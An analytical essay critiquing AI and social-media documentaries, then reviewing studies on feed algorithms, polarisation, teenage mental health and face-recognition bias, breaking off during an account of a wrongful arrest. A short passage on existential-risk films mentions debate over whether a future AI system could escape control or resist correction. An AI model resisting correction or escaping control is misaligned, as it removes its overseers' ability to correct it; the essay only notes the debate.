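Henderson thinks Orlowski does to viewers what he accuses Facebook of doing to users. Murphy's missing credentials are his best example. He also complains that the interviewees say little about what people gain from the internet and sneer at the companies' wealth, though several of them are very rich. The Psychologist would have liked to see the makers of useful tools such as PhotoDNA, which more than 200 organisations use to fight child sexual exploitation. Harris told Wiblin that the film focuses on the harms because everyone already knows the benefits.

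Raicu, who likes the interviews, points out a misleading edit. Someone off camera asks the technologists what the problem is, and Orlowski strings together their pauses so that they seem to have no answer, even though their answers make up most of the rest of the film. He also presents Harris's remark about deepfakes as a verdict on social media feeds, which is worse because it changes what Harris meant.

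Harris says in the film that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared, to show that social media is a new kind of danger. Loeb, Henderson and Masnick all pointed out that people did get upset about bicycles, and Masnick's main argument is that the alarm over social media is the usual panic about a new invention. Wiblin asked Harris how to tell a panic from a justified concern. Harris said that some old panics were right, and that television did isolate people much as its critics feared. He also said that most technology executives he knows keep their own children off social media. But executives can panic too, since they see the same news coverage as other parents.

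Harris has a better answer to the charge of exaggeration. He told Wiblin that some of the film's examples had gone out of date because campaigners had won. YouTube, for instance, said it had cut recommendations of conspiracy theories and similar videos by 70 to 80 per cent, and Harris asked why it would do that if there had been no problem. YouTube may have been responding to bad publicity, so the cut doesn't show how much harm the recommendations did. Harris also asks people to "blur your eyes" and judge the general direction of social media, not what one algorithm did in one month. This makes sense for a campaigner because the companies keep changing their algorithms, but it makes his claims very hard to disprove.

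Masnick's sharpest complaint is that the film never mentions Netflix's own recommender system, although Netflix once offered a $1 million prize for a better one. (Masnick first wrote that Netflix had funded the film, then added a note that it reportedly had not.) The filmmakers excuse Netflix because subscribers pay the same however much they watch. But Harris told Kantrowitz that Netflix, YouTube and Facebook all compete for the same limited supply of attention. If so, the excuse is weak, and advertising can't be the whole explanation for what is wrong with feeds.

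A film can manipulate its audience and still be right about social media feeds. Critics can also check a film in a way that outsiders can't check three billion separate feeds, because everyone who watched *The Social Dilemma* saw the same 94 minutes. Henderson could rewind to a name card, and Loeb could check the history of the bicycle.

### Three men playing software

Raicu suspects that some viewers never realise that the three men in the control room are software, and Chun worried that viewers would imagine real people reading their data. A viewer who makes this mistake could easily conclude that a few people in California run everybody else's lives and are immune themselves, because the three men aren't hooked on anything. The interviewees, however, say that they and their families are hooked too, and one of them says "We are all lab rats." The journalist Casey Newton thought the film's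 "cartoon super villain view of the world" resembled right-wing stories about a secret cabal.

Harris told Kantrowitz that there is no cabal in the film, only platforms that "have a mind of their own". The film portrays the algorithm as three men, and his defence still treats it as a mind. He was more persuasive about the details. An early Facebook employee had told him that users left alone to add friends stopped at about 150. The growth team then built a feature that suggested more people, and Harris says it picked those most likely to keep the user coming back. So the growth character's manner is invented, but his goal is real. Harris eventually agreed that the disconnect was "a fair critique", and said that the director had made the choice.

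Orlowski could have shown Ben's posts moving up and down as their scores changed. That would have been duller, but viewers would have seen that somebody could alter the score.

### Criticism of Coded Bias

Serious published criticism of *Coded Bias* is scarce. Amazon disputed Raji and Buolamwini's audit, and CSIS complains in its explainer that people confuse face classification with face recognition. These objections concern the research and the wider debate more than Kantayya's film, but they are relevant to it because she blurs the distinction between classification and recognition.

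That confusion weakens her film less than it might. Without the gender research, it would still have the London schoolboy, the Brooklyn tenants and Daniel Santos, whose complaints don't depend on how well software guesses gender.

A critic could also object that Kantayya groups a formula for grading teachers, a hiring tool and a network of police cameras together as "AI", although they share little technology. She could answer that all three harm people who can't see or contest a decision. That is a good reason to put them in one film, but it is less useful as a guide to legislation because the people affected wanted different things. Santos wanted to see how the formula worked, while the man who pulled up his jacket in London wanted no camera at all.

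Henderson's complaint about missing opponents also applies to *Coded Bias*, since most of its interviewees are researchers and campaigners. Vinsel's complaint about criti-hype mostly doesn't apply. In a 2024 essay, he urged scholars to study harms that people already suffer before turning to the latest hyped technology, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, and Kantayya had already done roughly that. But she slips into criti-hype when she covers China's supposed national score.

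### The same objections to films about existential risk

Vice has applied Vinsel's word, "criti-hype", to warnings that AI will kill everyone, arguing that people say such things when they are selling something. Muldowney and Bender make a similar complaint about *The AI Doc*. The argument is a good reason to distrust an executive who promotes his own product by stressing its terrible power, though a warning that benefits the speaker can still be true. It explains much less about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants the companies to stop, and it has little force against warnings about a specific ability that outsiders can test.

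Farrell's objection applies only partly to *The AI Doc*. The film does give the heads of AI companies a lot of screen time, and Harris returns as a guide. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who did the most to start the worry about superintelligence, were never repentant industry employees. The earlier critics who could complain of neglect are people like Gebru, who study present harm.

Leaked documents like Haugen's could reveal what an AI company's staff know about its current models and whether the company has misled the public about them, but they couldn't settle whether a later model will escape control.

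Casting an actor as the software would matter more in such a film than it did in *The Social Dilemma*. Nobody in the argument over feeds seriously thinks that Facebook's ranking formula has plans for Ben. But safety researchers and their critics disagree about whether a future system could form its own plans and resist correction, so a director who cast an actor in that role would be taking a side.

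## What studies show about feeds, polarisation and teenagers

Researchers have tested three claims in *The Social Dilemma*: that feeds draw people into extremism, set political camps against each other and damage teenagers' mental health. All three claims require a feed's ranking to change what people see, and what they see to change them. Researchers have good evidence that ranking by engagement changes what people see. They have mostly failed to find large, lasting changes in the people themselves, and they disagree about whether the effects are small or the experiments were too short and too narrow to detect them.

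### Extremism on YouTube

To find out whether real people follow Ben's path from ordinary videos to an extremist movement, a researcher needs to know what YouTube recommended, what people clicked on and what they would have watched anyway. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recorded the first two. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 American adults let a browser extension log their viewing and save the recommendations YouTube showed them. The researchers checked these against expert lists of 322 "alternative" channels, including Joe Rogan's, and 290 "extremist" ones, including former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke's.

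Only 6 per cent of participants watched any extremist video, and 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for four-fifths of the time spent on extremist channels. Most views came from people who already subscribed to such channels, and about half came straight after a visit to another website. Viewers had tended to express hostility towards women in a survey two years earlier.

Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit hole" events, using a strict definition. A person had to follow a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel than the one they were watching, without subscribing to that channel or any other of its kind. Three per cent of participants did this at least once, and 1 per cent reached an extremist channel this way. If the same were true of all 250 million or so American users, about 2.5 million people would have reached one, though following a single recommendation doesn't make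 someone an extremist.

Netflix released the film in the middle of this study, so rabbit holes were already rare when most viewers first heard about them. They may have been more common before 2019, when YouTube changed its recommendations after heavy criticism, but no one can rerun the old system to find out. The earlier survey doesn't settle the question either, because YouTube could have helped make those people hostile before they took it.

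What people would have watched anyway is harder to establish. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, approached it with automated accounts that copied real people. They took the viewing histories of 125 Americans, 93 of whom watched a lot of far-right material, and had four bots watch the same 60 videos from each history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had really chosen. The other three picked only from YouTube's recommendations, for instance by always taking the video marked "up next". The researchers scored each video's channel for partisanship, with zero as neutral, and calculated:

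preference = partisanship of the person's own path − partisanship of the recommended path

In an invented case, a person's next 60 videos average 0.20 to the right, while the "up next" bot's average 0.12, so the person went 0.08 further right than YouTube would have taken them. Real users usually went further right than the bots too. The gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. For centrists, who are closer to Ben at the start of the film, both the users' and the bots' videos stayed near neutral. When a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

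The word "preference" slightly understates YouTube's influence, since its recommendations had presumably helped to shape the real person's viewing too. Recommendations can also be milder than what a committed far-right viewer chooses and still be worse than no recommendations. The bots watched several months of videos in two or three days, and only as desktop users. Still, this is the best available comparison between the software and the person, and it does not support the idea that YouTube was pulling people to the right on average in 2023.

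Other audits have been less reassuring. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos, although the videos became only slightly more extreme as the accounts kept clicking. Such an audit shows what YouTube offers someone who follows every recommendation, but not whether a real person with the same tastes would have chosen something milder.

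None of this shows whether slanted recommendations change anyone's mind. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments on it with a total of 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four real YouTube recommendations. Three of the four agreed with the first video for some participants, and two of the four did for others.

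Slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Conservatives who got them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who got balanced ones. The researchers measured opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. Only one of the three experiments produced any significant shifts, of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. In the fourth experiment, some participants watched a sequence of minimum-wage videos that grew steadily more extreme, and their views ended up no different from those of people whose videos stayed at one level.

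The average session lasted 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on a small, susceptible group. They also avoided white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, the subjects that most worry YouTube's critics, for ethical reasons. Watching five videos on the minimum wage, one of the topics they did use, carries little risk of drawing someone into a movement.

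In a longer study, *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) asked 1,100 Americans in August 2021, and again a year later, whether they would support illegal or violent action for causes they believed in. They then compared the YouTube viewing of 52 people whose answers had become markedly more extreme with that of 286 whose answers had not. The videos watched by the people who had become more extreme contained 6.8 per cent more angry language and 13 per cent more language of grievance.

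The timing weakens this apparent support for the film. If YouTube were leading these 52 people deeper into extreme content, their videos should have become angrier over the year. Instead, angry language in their viewing fell by 31 per cent between the first quarter and the last, while it rose by 11 per cent in the other group's viewing. Chandio and Nithyanand also found that what channels produced mostly drove what audiences watched, though in the more extreme group anger spread in both directions. Researchers who study only the recommendations would miss the influence of audiences on channels, which resembles what happened in Poland when a party made its posts more negative to suit Facebook's ranking.

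### Turning the ranked feed off

The largest experiments on polarisation came from a collaboration between academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, and left others with the usual ranked one. The experiment lasted three months and included more than 23,000 people on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram.

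People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts, but 15.2 per cent more political material and 68.8 per cent more material from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not detectably change, including their disagreement about the issues and their dislike of the other party, which political scientists call affective polarisation.

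Related experiments had the same outcome. One removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which drastically cut the political news they saw. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* reports that this had no substantive effect on polarisation either. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes a third experiment, with about 63,000 users, in which the researchers removed political advertisements from some people's feeds for six weeks before the vote. They found no detectable effect on polarisation, turnout or what people thought of the candidates. That result counts against the idea that platforms can sell advertisers changes in people's beliefs.

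Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out a problem with the feed experiment. Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking after the election to slow false claims of voter fraud. According to University College Dublin, where one of the researchers works, the company introduced 63 such "break glass" measures from around the start of November 2020, and they cut views of misinformation by at least 24 per cent. Facebook had reversed them by the following March. For much of the experiment, people with the "normal" feed were therefore seeing less misinformation than usual.

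A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the normal feed showed 100 untrustworthy posts during the experiment and the chronological feed showed 169. If the emergency measures removed 24 per cent of such posts from the normal feed throughout, it would have shown about 132 without them, and the chronological feed's total would have been 28 per cent higher instead of 69 per cent. The measures covered only part of the period and may have removed more than 24 per cent, so neither figure is exact, but the 69 per cent figure does not prove that Facebook's ranking protects people from falsehood.

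The objection weakens the finding on polarisation less. An ordinary Facebook feed might have polarised people more than the one in the experiment, but nobody tested such a feed. Frances Haugen made a different criticism, which Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. She said that by the autumn of 2020 thousands of users had already joined enormous groups, whose posts would flood a chronological feed. On this view, the researchers switched off the ranking after it had already had its effect. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* adds that a chronological feed may be a poor alternative, so its failure to improve matters is weak evidence in favour of the ranked one.

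### Turning it on

An experiment on X gave Haugen's argument some support. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) worked without the company's help, relying on X's option to choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching ranking on as well as off.

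Switching off the ranked feed did not change users' political views, on average, as in the Meta experiment, but switching it on did. People who moved to the ranked feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological one to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, favourably. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which would take a person from the middle of the group to being more conservative than about 55 per cent of it.

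The most likely explanation is that people followed new accounts. Posts in X's ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. The ranking made posts by conservatives about 20 per cent more common, posts by liberals 3 per cent more common and posts by news organisations 58 per cent less common. People who moved to the ranked feed started following conservative activists, whose posts they would still see if they switched back to the chronological feed. This would explain why turning the ranking off has no effect on people who have used it for years, and it weakens the 2020 experiments as evidence that feeds are harmless.

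People who had chosen the chronological feed for themselves may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and the finding about switching to the algorithmic feed rests on only about 1,200 of them. The study also observed the conservative slant on only one platform, under one owner, in one summer. The result doesn't match what the film says about division. X's ranking moved some opinions to the right, mostly among Republicans and independents, but neither change of feed affected how strongly people identified with a party or how much they disliked the other one.

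### Hostile posts

Two other experiments more closely addressed the film's complaint that ranking by engagement rewards quarrels. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected the posts that Twitter's ranked feed chose for 806 users in early 2023 and those a chronological feed would have shown them, and asked the users about both. Of the political posts in the ranked feed, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent attacked the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in the chronological feed. Users said the ranked political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those posts to the chronological ones.

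This is good evidence for Harris's car-crash argument that attention isn't the same as preference. Milli and colleagues then reordered the posts by users' stated preferences. Anger and hostility fell, but so did the number of posts from the other political side, because people asked for fewer of them. A company that ranked posts by stated preferences instead of clicks might therefore make its feed less hostile but also less politically varied.

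Feeling worse about opponents just after reading a post does not amount to lasting hostility. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested longer exposure by reordering the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension, and a language model identified posts that expressed hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic acts. The extension moved these posts down for some people and up for others.

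People who saw fewer such posts warmed to the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more cooled by about the same amount. The researchers compare this with roughly three years of change in American public opinion. The change is small for one person, say from 30 to 32, but a platform could produce it in millions of people at once. A ten-day study can't show whether the effect would last or keep growing.

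Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts, which is probably why their experiment worked when a chronological feed, a much bigger change, did nothing. A chronological feed changes many things together. Facebook users given one in 2020 saw less incivility but more politics and more untrustworthy sources, and these may have cancelled out. The harm seems to depend on a particular kind of post that software can recognise and move, which gives companies and regulators something more useful to debate than whether algorithms are good or bad.

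### Teenagers and the self-harm figures

Haidt's figures in the film are startling and largely accurate. The 189 per cent rise among girls aged 10 to 14 matches American emergency department records of self-harm that Mercado and colleagues published in 2017. The rate rose from about 110 visits per 100,000 girls in 2009 to about 318 in 2015, or roughly one extra visit a year for every 480 girls. Many of the girls would have been treated and gone home the same day, so "admissions" is too strong a word.

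A trend like this can't identify its cause, because other changes in those years fit the timing equally well. National totals would be the same whether the extra visits came from girls who spent all evening on Instagram or from girls who had never opened it.

Part of the rise may also come from changes in how doctors looked for self-harm and recorded it. In *To What Extent Are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes in Reporting?*, the economists Corredor-Waldron and Currie (2024) examined New Jersey hospital records and attributed much of the increase in suicide-related visits to wider screening for depression and new rules for coding injuries. But suicides also rose, which wider screening can't explain. It is therefore reasonable to believe that American girls' mental health got worse and still doubt the film's explanation.

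Comparing teenagers with each other is better than comparing years. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The Association between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge object that this averages boys with girls and television with social media. They find a stronger correlation for girls and social media alone, of up to about 0.2, or about 4 per cent of the variation. Their objection is fair, because the film's claim was mainly about girls. But the correlation may also arise because unhappiness leads girls to spend more time on their phones.

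Researchers can get closer to an answer by following the same children over time to see whether social media use or symptoms rose first. Two large recent studies disagree. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata and colleagues, 2025) followed nearly 12,000 children in the United States from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's use of social media rose above that child's own average, more depressive symptoms tended to follow a year later, while a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. A University of Manchester study, reported in January 2026, followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the next year, in girls or in boys. The children differed in age and country, and both studies relied on what children said about their own habits, so neither result refutes the other.

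### Experiments on mental health

Experiments can test for cause, but most of them involve adults. The most informative one for young people was a natural experiment. Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time from 2004, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges still waiting. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This complicates the argument of *The Social Dilemma*, because the rollout took place before Facebook launched its News Feed in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin suspect that students felt worse from comparing themselves with their friends. If they are right, social media can do harm without ranking what people see.

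Researchers in the 2020 election project also paid people to leave the platforms altogether. Allcott and colleagues (2025) report in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* that six weeks away from Facebook improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with one week away. That would move an average person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations, and it seemed to come mainly from women under 25.

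Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist who doubts that social media does much harm, pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect of 0.088, which he could not distinguish statistically from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that he had mixed studies lasting a day with studies lasting weeks, and that people who give up something habit-forming feel worse before they feel better. Ferguson's figure is almost the same as the 0.085 from the college study, which Haidt's side cites as evidence of harm. The two sides disagree less about the size of the average effect than about whether it is real and whether it is large enough to matter.

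The effect might matter a good deal if the average hides a minority who suffer badly, or if the experiments underestimate what happens when everyone uses social media. A student who quits alone misses what friends arrange on Instagram, which wouldn't happen if they all quit together. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that American students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks by themselves, but would have paid $28 on average for everyone at their college, themselves included, to give it up. The disadvantage of quitting alone is also the best explanation of why people use a product that makes them unhappy.

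Changing the habits of whole groups of friends tests Haidt's argument much better than asking individual adults to leave Facebook. Early in 2026, researchers in Cambridge and Bradford announced a group trial with about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, in which some year groups would have a daily time limit and a night-time curfew on social media apps.

Official reviewers have read the same evidence and given different advice. The US Surgeon General warned in 2023 that nobody could yet conclude that social media was safe enough for children. Later that year, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences concluded that the research didn't show that social media changed adolescents' health across the whole population. These statements can both be true, because the Surgeon General was asking companies to prove their products safe, as drug makers must, while the committee was asking whether scientists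 had proved harm.

Almost all of this research measures time on social media or access to it. Very little isolates the effect of ranking, which *The Social Dilemma* blames. Isla cries because somebody mocked her looks in a comment, and she would also have seen that comment in a chronological feed. A feed that keeps her scrolling for another hour may expose her to more such comments. But researchers have not yet measured how much of the harm to girls like her comes from the software and how much from the people using it.

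## What tests and police use show about face recognition

Face recognition is much easier to test than a social media feed. A tester who knows who is in each photograph can count the software's mistakes, and the best software now makes far fewer than when Buolamwini began her audits. But laboratory tests can't show what a police officer will do with a match, and most of the known wrongful arrests depended on what officers did with one.

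### Gender Shades

Software can fail a whole group of people without anyone noticing if the test photographs include few of them. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that only 4.4 per cent of the 500 public figures in a US government collection were darker-skinned women. A program could have misjudged all of those women and still scored above 95 per cent.

They therefore built a new collection of portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians' names are public and their official portraits are free to use. These parliaments had unusually many women, and the countries' populations are near opposite ends of the world's range of skin colour. The software probably did better on these portraits than it would have on ordinary snapshots, because the sitters face the camera in decent light.

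Buolamwini and Gebru labelled portraits by skin type instead of race, because racial categories vary between countries and each covers many shades. They used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk, and counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Three people labelled the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist gave the definitive skin types. For gender they used only "male" and "female", because the software returned no other labels.

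In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table gives the percentage of each group whose gender the software got wrong.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

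IBM's product was right 88 per cent of the time overall, but its error rate for darker women was closer to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two possible answers than to its error rate for lighter men.

The African portraits were often of poorer quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and the members' skin types varied most. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women there, but none of the men or lighter-skinned women. This mostly rules out portrait quality as the explanation, but the cause remains open. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that face shape, or local ways of looking male or female, may matter as well as skin.

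All of this concerns face classification, not recognition. A program could classify a woman as a man every time and still match her correctly to her passport photo, so the 34.7 per cent error rate doesn't measure how often police software picks the wrong suspect. Buolamwini and Gebru didn't claim that it did, and they called for separate tests of identification and verification.

### The second audit and Amazon's objections

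In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) examined whether public embarrassment had led the companies to improve their systems. All three had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Face++'s rate fell from 34.5 per cent to about 4 per cent, while IBM's was still about 17 per cent.

The follow-up audit also tested two companies that the first had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 8.66 per cent of all the faces and 31.37 per cent of those of darker-skinned women. For Kairos, a smaller firm, the error rates were 6.60 and 22.50 per cent. The companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had named in the first audit now made far fewer errors than these two. This is decent evidence that naming them helped, although a company that knows which portraits a test will use can also prepare for them.

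Amazon objected that guessing gender isn't face recognition, that the audit had used an outdated version of its software, Rekognition, and that police should accept only matches with a confidence score of 99 per cent. The company said it had run its own recognition test, comparing similar parliamentary portraits with a million other faces, and found no false matches at that threshold.

Buolamwini replied that customers might still be using the older version, and that weakness in one face-analysis task was a good reason to examine the others. Amazon's own test was of the more relevant kind, but the company had not put Rekognition through NIST's tests, so outsiders had no independent check on the result. The advice about confidence scores also offered little reassurance, because the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Rekognition's best-known police customers, told Gizmodo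 that it didn't use a confidence threshold.

### NIST's test of matching

NIST published the missing test of face recognition in December 2019, a month before *Coded Bias* premiered. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. The researchers complained that many people had cited studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition.

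Critics could instead cite the tests' own results, in which false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In good-quality application photographs, these rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women's rates were usually two to five times men's. Rates of missed matches varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

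In the mugshots, Black people had a raised rate of false matches but also the lowest rate of missed ones, so "It works badly on Black faces" is too simple a summary. If software tends to give higher similarity scores to pairs of faces from one group, and the operator applies the same cut-off to everybody, that group will get fewer missed matches and more false ones.

Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. That fits Kantayya's argument that software is best at recognizing the kinds of faces its makers collect, though Grother and colleagues didn't investigate causes.

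A hundredfold difference between two very small error rates may matter for one task and not for another. Suppose software falsely matches two strangers once in a million comparisons for one group and once in 10,000 for another. Few people trying to unlock a stranger's phone would succeed at either rate. But if police compare one photograph with 1.6 million mugshots, and every comparison carries the same risk, they can expect about two false matches at the lower rate and 160 at the higher.

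In NIST's searches of an FBI collection of that size, false positives were higher for African American women. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) also reports an important exception, that the fairest algorithms were among the most accurate. Some developers, including the French company Idemia, supplied search algorithms in which NIST could detect no difference in false positives between groups. So even in 2019, most but not all face recognition software was racially biased.

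### Newer software and older police systems

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running comparison last updated in March 2025, covers verification and ranks each algorithm by the gap between its best and worst groups, out of 50 combinations of region, age and sex. According to the page, better cameras would solve only part of the problem. Bad lighting causes missed matches, but false positives occur even in pristine photographs, because two people look alike or because the algorithm was trained on too few faces like theirs.

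For identification, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it came first in NIST's latest mugshot searches, including one among 12 million people, and reached the top tier for fairness in false positives. Companies advertise their best results, but NIST set the test, and a test commissioned by the British government led to a similar conclusion about an Idemia algorithm in October 2025.

Police don't always have the newest software. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the Police National Database, which serves forces across Britain, was still running a version that the German company Cognitec had released in 2020. The National Physical Laboratory tested this version for the government, using photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and about 180,000 police custody pictures (*Accuracy and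 Equitability Evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, 2025). The testers searched for each volunteer twice, once with the volunteer's own picture in the database and once without it.

The results depended heavily on the threshold, the similarity score below which the software returns no match. In the table, the "right person found" column covers searches where the person was in the database. The other columns give the percentage of searches that returned someone even though the person was not in the database.

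| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | False match, White | False match, Asian | False match, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black volunteers was nearly 140 times the rate for White ones. Almost all the false matches among Black volunteers involved women, whose rate was 9.9 per cent. At 0.70 the ratio fell to about four, but false matches were far more common for everyone, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to harm. At 0.90 there were no false matches and so no difference in the rates, but the software missed the right person in about one search in 12, and more often when that person was Black.

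Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces had known about the bias for over a year and got a measure to reduce it overturned because the measure produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, which its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls "disappointing". The APCC, which represents elected police commissioners, concluded that the technology had gone into use without adequate safeguards.

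The government has bought an Idemia algorithm as a replacement. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports that, within a certain range of thresholds, the algorithm found the right person in all 3,513 searches and returned nobody in the searches where the person was absent. Differences between groups reappeared at a much stricter threshold, where it found 97.4 per cent of Asian volunteers and 92.5 per cent of Black volunteers.

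This is a very good result, but police work is harder than the test. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp, while investigators often start with a grainy still from a security camera. The test found no false matches, but only about 3,900 of its searches could have produced one. Even if those searches had been independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, the roughly 25,000 searches British police run each month could produce about 19 false matches.

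### False alerts in a crowd

In live face recognition, which Kantayya filmed in London, small error rates add up because the crowds are large. Suppose that 50,000 people walk past a camera and none of them is on the watchlist:

50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5 false alerts

50,000 × 1/1,000 = 50 false alerts

If ten wanted people also pass by and the software spots nine of them, 5 of 14 alerts are false at the lower rate, or 36 per cent. At the higher rate, 50 of 59 are false, or 85 per cent, even though the software raises no alert for 99.9 per cent of innocent passers-by. Carlo's figure of 98 per cent in *Coded Bias* could arise in the same way.

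The size of the watchlist affects the number of false alerts as much as the size of the crowd does. With many algorithms, a watchlist with ten times as many pictures makes a stranger about ten times as likely to be wrongly matched. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of volunteers walking through real crowds in London and Cardiff. At a threshold that some police operations have used, it estimated one false alert per 57,000 people with 1,800 faces on the watchlist, and one per 5,700 with 18,000 faces. In a crowd of 50,000, that means about one false alert with the smaller watchlist and about nine with the larger one.

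At a slightly lower threshold and with the longer watchlist, the false alert rate was 1 in 1,900 overall but about 1 in 375 for Black women, well outside the British guideline of fewer than 1 in 1,000. The laboratory judged the software equitable at the higher threshold because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But that judgment rests on seven false alerts involving three people, all Black or Asian, so the test was too small to show that the groups' false alert rates are equal.

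An earlier test also found that results depended on the software's settings. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) examined software from the Japanese company NEC for the London and South Wales police. According to the trade news site ID Tech, the chance of a false match was 1 in 6,000 at a threshold of 0.60, but at 0.58 and below, Black people were significantly more likely than others to be falsely matched.

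Live face recognition can be very accurate with good settings. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and reported that ten of about 2,000 alerts were false. That is about half of one per cent, so the film's figure of 98 per cent is no longer current. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure bias, but the number is not reassuring given the laboratory results.

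### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and young daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. They held him for about 30 hours. The state police had used face recognition to compare a poor still from the shop's security video with a large collection of photographs, and an examiner had picked out Williams's old driving licence picture. The state police warned Detroit in their report that the match was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest. Before the arrest, detectives showed six photographs to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft itself, and the contractor chose Williams.

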